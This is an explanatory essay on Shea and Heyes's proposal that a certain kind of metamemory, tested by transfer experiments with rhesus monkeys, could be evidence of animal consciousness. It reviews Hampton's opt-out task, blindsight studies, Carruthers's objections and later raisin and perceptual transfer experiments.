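# Nicholas Shea and Cecilia Heyes on metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness

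## The monkey that could decline a memory test

Some animals seem able to tell whether they remember something. In *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* (2009), the philosopher Nicholas Shea and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, both then at Oxford, asked what form this ability would have to take to be good evidence that an animal is conscious. They argued that the animal must represent its own memory of something it perceived, and that this representation must be able to arise in many situations and guide many different actions. Experimenters could test for this by changing the task and seeing whether the ability carries over.

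Shea and Heyes accept that there are good reasons, above all evolutionary continuity, to think many animals are conscious, but they thought a direct test was lacking. They based their proposal on an experiment that the psychologist Robert Hampton published in 2001, in which a rhesus monkey could decline a memory test before seeing it.

### The terms

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used it of bats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* separates this sense from two others, being awake and being able to perceive and respond to one's surroundings. Nobody disputes that animals are conscious in those two senses.

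Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. Hampton's later review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gives the example of a student who skips the exam questions she is unsure of and comes back to them at the end. Metamemory is metacognition about memory. People can judge whether they have a telephone number right without dialling it, an example given by Raj Persaud, a psychiatrist who reported on Hampton's monkeys for *Times Higher Education*.

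An object-level representation is about something other than the subject's own representations, as when someone sees that there is a red rose on the table. A meta-representation is about one of the subject's own representations, as when the same person thinks, an hour later, "I can remember that rose." The two are easy to confuse when describing an animal. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report the psychologist Josef Perner's warning that being in a state differs from knowing that one is in it, and that behaviour rarely distinguishes the two. A monkey that has forgotten a picture will do badly when asked to pick it out, but its poor performance doesn't show whether it registers that the memory is gone.

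In a memory task, a monkey sees a picture, retains some information about it after the picture disappears, and perhaps also keeps track of whether it still has that information. Shea and Heyes want to know whether the retained information is conscious, in the way that a scene is conscious for someone who shuts their eyes and visualises what they were just looking at. They propose that keeping track of the information is evidence that it is conscious. This doesn't follow from the definition of metacognition, since researchers disagree about whether metacognition has to involve awareness. According to Subias and colleagues, there is now a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, but someone could accept this and still think that no macaque has ever been conscious of anything.

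### Why similar behaviour leaves the question open

The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and in humans some of those mechanisms run without consciousness. This weakens the case most people would make for their dog being conscious, which is that it looks pleased, seeks company and learns.

Shea and Heyes illustrate this with a learned blink. If an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and then blows a puff of air at a person's eye, the person learns to blink at the tone. In "delay conditioning" the puff arrives while the tone is still sounding, and in "trace conditioning" it arrives shortly after the tone has stopped. The learned blink looks much the same in both, but the studies they cite suggest that only trace conditioning requires people to be aware that the tone predicts the puff. So an animal's blink at a tone does not by itself indicate whether the animal learned it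 consciously. Hampton adds that people also learn skills without introspection.

An animal's evolutionary closeness to humans is only limited evidence that it is conscious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, evolutionary continuity is consistent with only humans being able to learn chess, and a critic can always look for some difference between the species and use it to deny that the animal is conscious. On Shea and Heyes's view, finding an animal that solves a problem a human would solve by metamemory is barely a first step. They conclude that experiments are needed to find out whether the animal uses the mechanism that people use when they do the task consciously.

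### Monkeys with blindsight

A well-known series of experiments by the neuroscientists Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig seems at first to provide the test that is needed. It concerns blindsight, a condition in some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. These people say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when experimenters make them guess, they do far better than chance. According to the survey *Roots of blindsight*, researchers who used such forced choices from the 1970s on found that patients who reported altered or no awareness could make a wide range of visual discriminations.

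Cowey and Stoerig worked with monkeys that had comparable damage on one side of the brain, which impaired vision in the right half of the visual field but not the left. In one of the two tasks Shea and Heyes describe, the localisation task, a target appeared on a screen, equally often on either side, and the monkey earned food by touching it. When the targets were of suitable intensity, the monkeys were correct almost 100% of the time, even in the "blind" half.

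The detection task also let the monkeys respond "nothing there", by touching a box that was always on the screen. During training, half of the trials had a target in the normal half of the visual field, and the monkey earned food by touching it. The other trials were blank, and the monkey earned food by touching the box. Once the monkeys had mastered this, the experimenters added targets in the blind half on 5% of trials. They rewarded the monkey for either response on these probes, so it had no incentive to favour one and could not learn a right answer. An undamaged monkey consistently touched the target. The damaged monkeys touched the box on 92–98% of probes, though they had shown in the first task that they could locate such targets.

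The result held up in a later study by Cowey and Stoerig (1997), *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*. All three of their monkeys treated a light in the impaired field as a blank trial, even though it was clearly bright enough to detect. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys had blindsight in that field and lacked phenomenal vision there. Allen-Hermanson, in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, observed that many readers considered the discovery very important for the study of animal consciousness.

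Someone who doubts that any monkey has visual experience can still accept every number above. The doubter will say that an intact monkey processes visual information by at least two routes, both unconscious. One triggers the response the monkey has learned to make to targets, and the other guides its hand when the task requires it to locate something. On this account, the damage destroys the first route and spares the second, and the monkey touches the box because nothing has triggered its trained response. Interpreting that touch as "I had no experience of a light" requires already believing that an undamaged monkey does experience the light when it touches it, which the experiment doesn't test.

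Cowey and Stoerig were studying whether damage to this part of the cortex has the same effects in monkeys and in people, or whether visual functions moved to other parts of the brain during human evolution, in which case the effects should differ. For that purpose, they could reasonably assume, without arguing for it, that a healthy monkey sees consciously. Shea and Heyes call the assumption plausible and say that the research puts it to good use. But they object that it rests on an analogy with one's own case: I am usually conscious of the things I respond to, so I suppose that a monkey responding to similar things is conscious of them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same findings as a sign that the visual consciousness of intact monkeys is similar to ours. This is still an argument from analogy, but the findings strengthen it because the same injury separates the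 same two abilities in both species, which is a more specific likeness than a general resemblance in behaviour.

### Hampton's experiment

Hampton's design borrows the idea of giving an animal an extra response with which to comment on its own state, and applies it to memory. According to Hampton's review, the monkeys first learned to match to sample: they saw a picture and later had to pick it out from among others. Hampton then lengthened the delay between the two steps until the monkeys scored above chance but below perfect, because if an animal always remembers, or never does, the experimenter has nothing to compare its choices with.

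In the experiment that interests Shea and Heyes, a trial went as follows.

1. The monkey saw one of four pictures on a screen. The set of four was new each day.
2. The screen went blank for between 12.5 and 200 seconds.
3. On most trials two flags then appeared, and the monkey had to touch one of them.
4. If it touched the test flag, all four pictures came up. Picking the one it had seen earned a peanut, which monkeys like, and a mistake earned nothing.
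5. If it touched the escape flag, there was no test and it received a pellet of ordinary monkey food for certain.

On about a third of the trials at each delay, only the test flag appeared, so the monkey had to take the test whether or not it would have declined. These are the forced trials. The chosen trials are those on which the monkey could have declined but took the test.

A monkey that remembers the picture should take the test and try for the peanut. One that has forgotten has only one chance in four of guessing right, so the sure pellet may well be the better choice. The monkey had to choose before the four pictures appeared, so it could not use hesitation over them as its cue.

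### Delay or memory

The monkey declined the test more often after longer delays. Since memories fade, it could have been consulting its memory and declining when the memory was weak. But it could also have learned over many trials that tests tend to go well when the picture was recent and badly when it was long ago. It would then be acting on an object-level representation of how much time has passed, and would need no representation of its memory. A person with a stopwatch could make the same choices without any access to what the monkey remembers.

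The forced trials separate the two explanations, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after a long delay the monkey remembers on half of the trials and guesses on the rest, and that a quarter of its guesses are correct. On forced trials it will be right on the 50% it remembers and on a quarter of the other 50%, or 62.5% in total. In general, if *m* is the share of trials on which the monkey remembers and *g* is the chance that a guess is correct, accuracy on forced trials is *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*.

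If the monkey can choose but decides only by the length of the delay, its decision has no connection with whether the memory survived on that particular trial. The tests it takes after a long delay are therefore the same mixture of remembered and forgotten pictures as the forced ones, and it again scores 62.5%, whether it escapes on half of the long-delay trials or on nine in ten. A monkey that goes by its memory takes the test when it remembers and escapes when it does not, so it scores close to 100%. In the table, both monkeys escape at the same rates, and there is also an invented short delay after which the memory survives nine times in ten.

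| Invented case | Memory survives | Tests declined (either animal) | Accuracy, forced trials | Chosen trials, going by delay | Chosen trials, going by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 90% | 10% | 92.5% | 92.5% | near 100% |
| Long delay | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | near 100% |

The two animals' accuracy on chosen trials differs slightly after the short delay and much more after the long one. How often they decline the test does not distinguish them.

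Chosen and forced trials have to be compared separately at each delay. If the two rows are pooled, with equal numbers of short and long trials, the animal that goes by delay scores about 82% on chosen trials and 77.5% on forced ones. It appears to know something about its memory only because it took more of the easy tests. Even imperfect monitoring can be detected. A monkey that took every long-delay test whose answer it remembered, and half of those whose answer it had forgotten, would score 75% on them, well above the forced 62.5%.

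Hampton's monkey behaved like an animal that bases its choice on its memory. On forced trials its accuracy fell as the delay grew, so it was forgetting. On trials where it chose to take the test, its accuracy stayed high even at the longer delays. The monkey was therefore choosing its flag based on something that varied between trials with the same delay and correlated with whether it was about to succeed. Shea and Heyes think the most plausible candidate is the strength of the monkey's own memory of the picture, and they count the result as good evidence of meta-representation. This explanation also fits Hampton's finding that the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test when he showed no picture at the start of a trial.

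This is strong evidence against the delay explanation but weaker evidence for the positive claim, which depends on excluding every other cue the monkey might have used. The result at varied delays also came from only one animal, and Shea and Heyes said they would like to see it in more. Hampton reviewed the alternatives eight years later and judged introspection the most likely explanation of his own results, but he wanted the conclusion held only tentatively. His account of introspection covers several possibilities. The monkey might detect that a memory is present without knowing its content, call up an image and judge by its vividness, or recall the episode of seeing the picture. The data are consistent with all three, and merely detecting that a memory is present seems much less like conscious remembering than the other two.

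Hampton wrote in his 2001 paper that he was not trying to study what his monkeys subjectively experienced, and that the experiences that go with remembering cannot be studied in nonhuman animals. Marc Hauser, an expert on animal intelligence then at Harvard, told Persaud that the findings were an important advance but that it was still unclear what the monkeys' memories were like as experiences. Shea and Heyes agree that the experiment, as it stands, is not evidence of consciousness, but they do not accept that experiments of this kind could never provide such evidence.

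## Which kind of metamemory would count as evidence

Shea and Heyes get from Hampton's monkey to a test for consciousness in four steps.

1. People do some tasks in a certain way only when they are conscious of what the task turns on. If researchers can describe the mechanism people then use without mentioning consciousness, and find it in an animal, they have good evidence that the animal is conscious.
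2. Hampton's monkey probably had a meta-representation of its memory of the picture.
3. A meta-representation is not good evidence of consciousness on its own, because a computer that keeps track of its own memory registers has one.
4. Something must therefore be added. Shea and Heyes add that the animal can form the representation in many situations and use it for many actions. They call the result condition C.

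### From people to animals

Shea and Heyes call a task "consciousness-involving" if succeeding at it, or doing it in a particular way, correlates with people reporting that they are aware of what is relevant to the task. On the evidence they had in 2009, trace conditioning of the blink was a likely example, but delay conditioning was not.

Rabbits can't report anything, so a link between trace conditioning and what people report can't be used directly to study them. The next step would be to find out what trace conditioning can do in people, which brain processes it depends on and what disrupts it. Researchers could then test a rabbit for a mechanism that fits this description. For metamemory, Shea and Heyes describe only what the mechanism does, though they would welcome brain data as further support.

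Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, raises a difficulty for projects of this sort by arguing that behaviour reveals what a mental state represents but never whether the state is conscious. A state that is conscious in people could therefore, on his view, produce the same behaviour unconsciously in an animal. His example is Helen, a macaque who learned to steer around obstacles and catch flies in midair after researchers at Cambridge removed her primary visual cortex in the 1960s. In people, such damage leaves only blindsight.

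Helen's case is a reason not to infer consciousness from fluent behaviour, and Shea and Heyes also refuse to do so. But Rosenthal's worry applies to mechanisms too, because a mechanism that always accompanies consciousness in people might operate without it in monkeys. Their method does not rule this out. The inference starts from humans, the one species that can report its experiences, and it gets stronger as the match between the human and monkey mechanisms gets more detailed.

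### Does the monkey represent its memory?

Hampton suggested that his monkey might have an internal "flag" for whether a memory was present, unrelated to the flags on the screen. Shea and Heyes ask why such a marker should count as a representation. They use a sufficient condition from Shea's earlier work: an animal's internal state represents something if the animal acquired the state by learning, the state correlates with a condition of some other system and leads to behaviour, and the behaviour makes sense given that condition. The monkey's marker meets these requirements. It varied with how well the monkey remembered the picture, whichever picture that was, and taking the test makes sense when the memory is good.

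Shea and Heyes work out what the marker represents by considering when it would be wrong. Intuitively, the monkey makes a mistake if it takes the test after forgetting the picture, or declines the test while it still remembers. The marker's content is therefore something like "I have a memory of a visual stimulus", although the monkey's representation need not be structured like a sentence.

Peter Carruthers thinks the monkey needs to represent only the world. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, describes the early version of his account, which uses beliefs and desires of different strengths. Suppose an animal earns food by pressing one key when a screen is densely dotted and another when it is sparse, and gets a time-out for mistakes. A screen near the boundary gives it a weak belief that the pattern is dense and an equally weak belief that it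 is sparse. Because it wants the food and wants to avoid the time-out, its desire to press the "dense" key is as strong as its desire not to. Carruthers adds a gatekeeping mechanism that stops the animal from acting when rival plans are too close in strength and makes it look for more information. On this account, Hampton's monkey would decline the test because it had only a weak belief about which picture it had seen.

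Couchman and colleagues, whom Comstock quotes, replied that the gatekeeper assesses the output of other cognitive processes and is therefore metacognition. Comstock disagrees, comparing the gatekeeper to the metal strips in a thermostat, which respond to heat mechanically. This comparison would not settle the question for Shea and Heyes, because a mechanical process can involve representations by their undemanding standard. They would need to know whether some state in the animal has the function of tracking the strength of its beliefs.

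The later version replaces the contest between beliefs with an estimate of risk. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, propose that animals imagine the available actions, anticipate the outcomes and feel drawn to one or put off by another, as people do when they decide without words. If the monkey still has the picture in working memory, which holds information for immediate use, the test feels like a good bet. If the picture is gone or degraded, the sure pellet feels better. The task therefore requires the monkey "to have a memory, not to monitor its memory". In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers argues that it would be enough for the monkey to follow a rule of taking the test only if X was on the screen, where X is whatever it now has an image of. This rule is about the screen, even though a person who followed it might well say afterwards, "If I could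 recall the picture, I took the test".

Findings from capuchin monkeys support the later account. In a task with two possible answers, capuchins, unlike macaques, made no sensible use of the option to decline, and some researchers concluded that they lack metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested instead that capuchins mind risk less. When experimenters raised the number of answers to six, which cut the chance of a correct guess from half to less than 20%, capuchins began to decline the hard trials.

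The other finding is from a study that Carruthers and Williams ran with Nicholson and others. Autistic and non-autistic adults did an opt-out task modelled on the ones given to monkeys, and also judged how confident they were in their answers. Carruthers had predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still opt out sensibly. The autistic group did as well as the others at opting out, but worse at judging their confidence. Scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated in both groups. Carruthers and Williams accept that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, one of which doesn't involve reading minds, but they see little reason to believe it.

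The missing correlation also matters for condition C. If people opted out using a representation that was available for many purposes, one would expect it to inform their confidence judgments too. The study tested uncertainty about a discrimination, not the kind of memory Hampton tested, and Shea and Heyes never say that people can do an opt-out task only by conscious recall. Still, people seem able to opt out sensibly by some means that doesn't meet condition C, so a monkey that opts out may be doing the same.

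Shea and Heyes had only the early version to respond to. They pointed out that it attributes beliefs and desires to animals, which are sophisticated states, whereas their own account requires only a simple marker that happens to be about a memory. Neither account is clearly simpler. This answers the objection that they read too much into the monkey's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the monkey has such a marker.

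The dispute is over whether the monkey uses some internal state in addition to its memory of the picture. Shea and Heyes say they have assumed that it does. Carruthers and Williams deny that it has to, because having a memory already involves acting differently than one would without it. They also see no reason to call this "procedural" metacognition, a term that Proust (2019) uses for monitoring that doesn't represent mental states as such.

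The object-level account works best when the picture is either in mind or gone. It is less convincing where Carruthers says the monkey should take the test if its image is "sufficiently vivid", because vividness is a property of the image, not of the picture that was on the screen. A process that adjusts the choice to how vivid the image is, whatever the image shows, looks much like the marker that Shea and Heyes describe. But Hampton's results don't settle whether vividness guided the monkey's choices, so we can say only that the second premise is probably true.

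### Why representing a memory is not enough

Shea and Heyes distinguish what a representation is about from how sophisticated it is, and neither determines the other. They call a representation "low level" if it can be correct or incorrect but is not a belief, a desire or anything of that kind. It need not involve concepts or give the animal a reason for acting.

| | About the world | About one's own representations |
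|---|---|---|
| High level | Believing that there was a red rose | Believing that one can remember a red rose |
| Low level | A learned state that tracks how long ago the trial began | A computer's record of its own memory registers |

The monkey's marker is the same kind of state as the computer's record. Computers at the time were very unlikely to be conscious, so Shea and Heyes conclude that a state of this kind is not good evidence of consciousness in a monkey.

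Shea's later work makes such states look even more common. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2014) argues that a well-studied signal from dopamine neurons in the midbrain is a meta-representation. The brain estimates how much reward a behaviour will bring, and the signal indicates that this estimate was inaccurate, as *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains. Such signals occur in people, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects. If Shea is right, ordinary learning from reward involves some meta-representation, so finding this kind tells us little more about an animal's consciousness than finding that the animal learns. A critic could also conclude that his standard for meta-representation is too easy to meet.

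Comstock holds that metacognition is conscious by definition, because nobody can think about their own thinking without being conscious of what they are doing. On this view, anyone who feels nothing while supposedly doing so isn't metacognising. Comstock suspects that "implicit" metacognition isn't really metacognition, but calls this a semantic question.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "metacognition". Shea and Heyes use it for states that a computer can have, which Comstock wouldn't call metacognition. Under Comstock's definition, Hampton's result would not be enough to show that a monkey has metacognition. Researchers would also need the evidence that Shea and Heyes want before they call the monkey conscious.

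One disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Comstock also describes metacognition by what it does, as surveying one's memory and using the result to guide behaviour, and holds that nobody could do this unconsciously. That is a substantive claim about minds, supported largely by how the activity seems to the person doing it. This support is weak, because Comstock warns elsewhere in the paper that people often misjudge when they are metacognising. The computer that tracks its registers is a counterexample unless "surveying" already means something conscious.

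### Condition C

Shea and Heyes look for a further requirement, about function, that a simple meta-representation would have to meet to count as evidence of consciousness. They allow that there may be requirements about the brain too, such as activity in the prefrontal cortex.

Shea and Heyes first consider requiring the representation to have propositional structure, which means it must be a thought whose parts combine somewhat like those of a sentence. This requirement comes from Rosenthal's higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious if one has a thought that one is in it. Rosenthal doesn't restrict such thoughts to creatures with language, but they object that it is very hard to show that a creature without language has them. Psychologists often study concepts in animals by seeing whether they sort varied stimuli together, and an animal could do this without any sentence-like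 thought.

Rosenthal has since argued that very many animals have thoughts about their own sensations. An infant has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and he thinks it can represent this link only by having a thought that one kind of sensation goes with another. Animals learn such links too. He considers the objection that they might do so by picking up statistical regularities, and replies that they will represent many of the links in thought as well. He may be right, but this doesn't solve the problem Shea and Heyes raised of how an experimenter could tell whether an animal has such thoughts.

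Carruthers proposed another candidate in 2000, that meta-representation makes only fine-grained contents conscious. A visual experience can capture a shade of red much more finely than the word "red" does. Shea and Heyes grant that this fits what it is like to recall a picture. But the proposal requires every perceptual experience to be fine-grained, and they point out that the felt location of a touch on one's back seems coarse. Even if all experiences are fine-grained, this might not be what makes them conscious.

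To choose a kind of metamemory, Shea and Heyes start from the philosopher John McDowell's idea that a conscious state can serve as a reason for what one thinks and does. They adopt a less demanding version from the psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who hold that conscious information is available for the rational control of action. When I recall a picture and predict that I will recognise it, I could use that recollection for almost anything I chose to do. A subject therefore meets condition C if it represents that it has a memory of something it perceived, and if this representation can arise in varied situations and guide a range of actions. The subject here is whatever has the memory, and it need not have a sense of self.

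The requirement about situations is that the representation must track the memory's strength whatever weakened the memory, whether a long delay, a poor view of the picture or a distraction. A monkey whose marker worked only for delays would fail this requirement. A monkey that could use the marker only to choose between Hampton's two flags would fail the requirement about actions. Hampton's result doesn't rule out either failure, because training might have given the monkey a way of tracking its memory that worked only in that set-up.

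How hard condition C is to meet depends on what "can" means. An animal can learn almost anything given enough training, so a generous reading would let nearly every animal pass. In a footnote, Shea and Heyes say that they are deliberately vague here, but the rough idea is that the animal could put the representation to a new use simply because its preferences changed or because different behaviour was now rewarded. It may have to learn what the new situation requires, but it must not have to relearn how to keep track of what it remembers. As an invented example, suppose a monkey is given a lever that brings the picture back for a second look. It will need time to discover what the lever does. If it meets condition C, it should then pull the lever mostly when it has forgotten the picture, without being trained again to tell when it has forgotten.

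Shea and Heyes want a condition that is neither too strong nor so weak that unconscious systems meet it. To guard against a condition that is too weak, they look to research on people, which would show whether the condition is met when, and only when, people report a conscious memory. They reached condition C by reflecting on their own experience, which they call weak support but enough for a hypothesis.

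A condition can also be so strong that only humans could meet it, as a requirement for verbal report would be, and this would deny consciousness to animals before anyone had tested them. Comstock's own proposal runs a similar risk. The proposal is to match trained people's reports of metacognition with bodily responses, brain activity, types of cell and genes, and look for the same profile in animals. Comstock mentions spindle neurons, large cells that great apes, elephants and many cetaceans have but that researchers have not found in monkeys. If these cells turned out to be involved in human metacognition, Comstock might count their absence against a monkey that had passed the behavioural tests.

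To avoid setting too strong a condition, Shea and Heyes accept only one that they could test in animals. This is a good rule for research, but it gives no reason to think that the condition identifies consciousness. They concede that consciousness may depend on the ability to report verbally, or something close to it, and say only that the case for this is too weak to justify ruling animals out.

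### Evidence of consciousness, or consciousness itself

Condition C could be good evidence of consciousness without being what consciousness consists in, just as a barometer reading is good evidence of a coming storm without being part of it. Shea and Heyes claim only that condition C is evidence, which someone can accept while rejecting every higher-order theory. Their claim requires that condition C and consciousness reliably occur together. Failing the test would not show that an animal is unconscious, unless people turn out never to be conscious without meeting the condition.

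Higher-order theorists could also treat condition C as the additional requirement that makes a meta-representation sufficient for consciousness. My being conscious of a picture now would then depend partly on what I could do with my representation of that memory in situations that may never arise. Shea and Heyes don't commit themselves to this view, but they note that higher-order theories already make consciousness depend on such dispositions.

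At the end of their paper, Shea and Heyes ask whether meta-representation is still needed once they have added wide availability to it. Perhaps it would be good evidence of consciousness if the animal could use its memory of the picture in many ways, whether or not it also represented that it had the memory. Their abstract describes the crucial evidence this way, as a memory trace that lets the animal use information about a past stimulus in a range of behaviours.

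This brings them close to global workspace theory, which Baars proposed and Dehaene developed. On this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to most of them at once, so that it can inform planning, speech and movement. Shea and Heyes note that Dehaene offers this broadcasting as a necessary and sufficient condition for consciousness, a much stronger claim than they make for condition C.

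The change would also make Carruthers's objection much less damaging. Carruthers says that the brain broadcasts the contents of working memory widely, and that a memory may guide behaviour without anything classifying it as a memory. On his account, Hampton's monkey consulted the remembered picture without representing anything about its own mind. If availability is the criterion, this could still be a first sign of consciousness, and researchers would then ask what else the monkey could do with the picture. But metamemory would no longer be a special kind of evidence, because any experiment that showed a remembered picture guiding many kinds of behaviour would be equally good evidence.

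Shea and Heyes leave testing this idea for another paper. The most informative case would be a person who could use a remembered picture freely but couldn't tell whether they remembered it. Such a case would be hard to interpret, because researchers find out whether a person's memory is conscious by asking, and "I remember the picture" is already a judgment about one's own memory. Carruthers offers autistic people as a partial case, because they often have severe difficulty representing mental states yet retrieve and use memories successfully.

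## What transfer tests have shown, and what passing them would prove

Shea and Heyes thought it very plausible that Hampton's monkey would meet condition C, but his experiment had not tested for it. They proposed two kinds of transfer test, one for each half of the condition, and an animal would have to pass both.

### The proposed tests

The first kind of test changes what weakens the memory. A monkey would learn Hampton's task, in which the delay varies, and would then get occasional probe trials with a short, fixed delay, in which the picture stays up for a shorter or longer time. If the monkey consults its memory, it should decline the test more often after a glimpse than after a long look. On these probes the experimenter would give or withhold the reward regardless of which picture the monkey picked. Otherwise the monkey could learn from the probes that it is rewarded less often after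 a glimpse, and could use the length of the look as a cue, just as it could use the delay.

The monkey might still have learned this from daily life before the experiment. Shea and Heyes therefore suggest varying the interference, for instance by showing distracting pictures before or after the one to be remembered. To rule out earlier learning altogether, they would weaken the memory directly, by chemical or electrical means, because daily life does not teach a monkey what to expect after such treatment. Sham treatments would serve as a control.

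The second kind of test changes what the monkey does with the information. It might have to pull one of two levers instead of touching a flag, or the memory test might change so that it must pick the picture it did *not* see. Shea and Heyes allow the monkey time to learn the new rules and predict that it will "eventually" decline in the old pattern. This prediction is weak because a monkey learning to decline from scratch would also eventually reach that pattern. Experimenters would have to show that trained monkeys reach it sooner than novices, or that they decline sensibly as soon as they know what each lever does.

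### Public and private cues

Researchers call a cue public if an observer could use it as well as the animal can, and private if only the animal has access to it. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, gives the example of someone whose friend asks for help spelling a word. She can go by her record as a speller, which the friend also knows, or she can try to recall the spelling, which tells her something the friend can't observe. The delay in Hampton's task is a public cue, and so is an animal's own hesitation, since an observer can time it.

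*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a well-known experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys saw six pictures, picked out the one that reappeared among nine, and then touched an icon for high or low confidence. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors. But Shea and Heyes point out that they could have based this choice on how quickly they had answered.

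Shea and Heyes also had doubts about an experiment by Foote and Crystal (2007), who reported metamemory in rats. The rats declined a test by poking their noses into a hole. On forced trials the hole was unlit but still there, so some errors may have come from rats trying to use it. The rats gave their answers at fixed places, so they could have based their choices on body position.

The psychologist Mike Le Pelley went further in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), using simulations to argue that simple reward learning can lead animals to opt out sensibly. In the task with dense and sparse screens, either answer earns food only about half the time near the boundary, while the value of declining stays the same. An animal that only learns how rewarding each response is on each sort of screen will decline near the boundary, and it need not register any uncertainty.

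This explanation requires an observable cue for the animal to learn about, and a transfer test removes that cue. A monkey could still have learned from rewards and failures that it tends to lose the peanut when its memory is faint, and it would then carry the habit to any task in which its memory was faint. Shea and Heyes can accept this, because they only need to rule out an observable cue, and on their account the animal acquires its marker by learning.

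### Raisins under cups

Templer and Hampton (2012), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, set out to test whether learned associations of this kind could explain the monkeys' choices. Templer's master's thesis, *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2009), details what appear to be the same experiments. Six monkeys watched an experimenter hide two raisins under one of four cups. After a delay behind a screen, a monkey could turn over one cup, or slide aside a panel and take one guaranteed raisin. If a monkey has a chance *p* of picking the right cup, turning one over yields 2*p* raisins on average, which beats the guaranteed raisin when *p* is above one half, whereas a random guess yields only half a raisin on average.

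In the first experiment the monkeys were right on 80% of the tests they chose and 61% of those they were forced to take, a difference similar to the one Hampton found. But they found the two nearer cups easier and declined more often when the raisins were under the farther ones. When Templer analysed near and far cups separately, the advantage on chosen tests was no longer significant, so the monkeys could have been deciding whether to take the test by where the food was.

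The three transfer tests avoid this problem. In one, the experimenter hid nothing, and the monkeys declined the test 96% of the time, compared with 31% on normal trials. The difference appeared in the first session, and two of the monkeys never took the test on such a trial, so those two could not have learned that they would fail it.

In another experiment, Templer mixed delays of 3 and 96 seconds with the delay each monkey was used to. The monkeys declined less than 1% of tests after 3 seconds and 91% after 96. On forced trials they were right 92% and 29% of the time, so a test was worth about 1.8 raisins after the short delay and 0.6 after the long one. A monkey could have made the same choices by learning what a test was worth at each delay, and it had 20 sessions with ordinary rewards to learn this. Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests at 96 seconds would help check this explanation,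 but the monkeys chose to take only seven or eight tests each on average at that delay, and just two of the six were significantly more accurate on those than on forced tests.

The last test made remembering easier by having the experimenter lift the baited cup a second time to give the monkey another look at the raisins. The monkeys declined 33% of these tests, compared with 56% after a single look. This counts against the idea that they declined whenever something odd happened, which would also have explained their behavior when nothing was hidden. The animals differed greatly, however. Four of the six remembered significantly better after the second look, and three of those four also declined significantly less.

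Templer and Hampton conclude that the monkeys made a "private assessment of memory". The evidence supports this, and it bears on the first half of condition C, since the monkeys used the decline response sensibly when the experimenters altered the memory in several ways. It has little bearing on the second half, because the response and the memory task stayed the same.

### From seeing to remembering

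In a thesis, Brown tested whether monkeys could carry the decline response to quite different tasks. Brown, Templer and Hampton published a later version of the study in 2017. Twelve monkeys learned to find a circle of a certain size among three others, and eight of them learned to decline when the sizes were hard to tell apart. Brown then gave them new tasks and analysed only the first session in which they could decline.

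| New task | Monkeys | Did they decline harder tests more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | No significant difference; two monkeys declined everything |
| Length of an arc | 7 | More on the hardest than on the easiest, but no reliable overall trend |
| Rotation | 7 | Yes |
| Memory for a picture, choosing with the test in view | 7 | Yes |
| Memory for a picture, choosing before the test appeared | 6 | Yes overall, but hardest against easiest fell just short of significance |

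The memory tasks matter most for Shea and Heyes. The same four pictures appeared on every test, so the display didn't indicate whether a test was hard. In the last task, the monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before seeing the pictures, as in Hampton's experiment. But transfer was weaker in that task, and the monkeys were not significantly more accurate on tests they chose than on forced ones. Summing up this line of work, Hampton (2019) says that monkeys generalise "at least weakly" from one domain to another.

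The monkeys got better at transferring as they met more tasks. Brown suggests that they had a private feeling of uncertainty from the start, but that the appearance of the screen was a more obvious cue, and they turned to the feeling only once the screens kept changing. If so, they were learning to use a representation they already had, which condition C allows. But the results also fit the possibility that the monkeys built up the representation over months of training, which condition C does not allow.

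Six of the twelve monkeys had already taken part in the raisin experiments, so for some of them Brown's task was probably not the first memory test they could decline. The monkeys are therefore better described as extending an old skill to new material than as discovering during the task that the decline button also works for memories.

Some of the cues monkeys rely on are also misleading. The University of Rochester's *Monkey sees. . . monkey knows?* (2017) describes an experiment in which monkeys were more confident of remembering high-contrast pictures, an illusion that people share. Ferrigno et al. (2019) conclude that both species base confidence partly on conspicuous features of what they see. This makes the monkey's marker a less pure measure of memory than condition C suggests. But a shared error is also better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared success, because different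 mechanisms can all get a task right but are less likely to produce the same error.

### New uses for the same information

The second half of condition C concerns what else the animal can do with its representation, such as look again. Templer describes experiments in which apes and rhesus monkeys could find food hidden in one of several tubes. They bent down to look through the tubes more often when they had not seen where the food went. Brown gives a simpler explanation, called response competition, in which an animal that has seen the food reaches for it at once, while one that hasn't is free to do other things, including looking.

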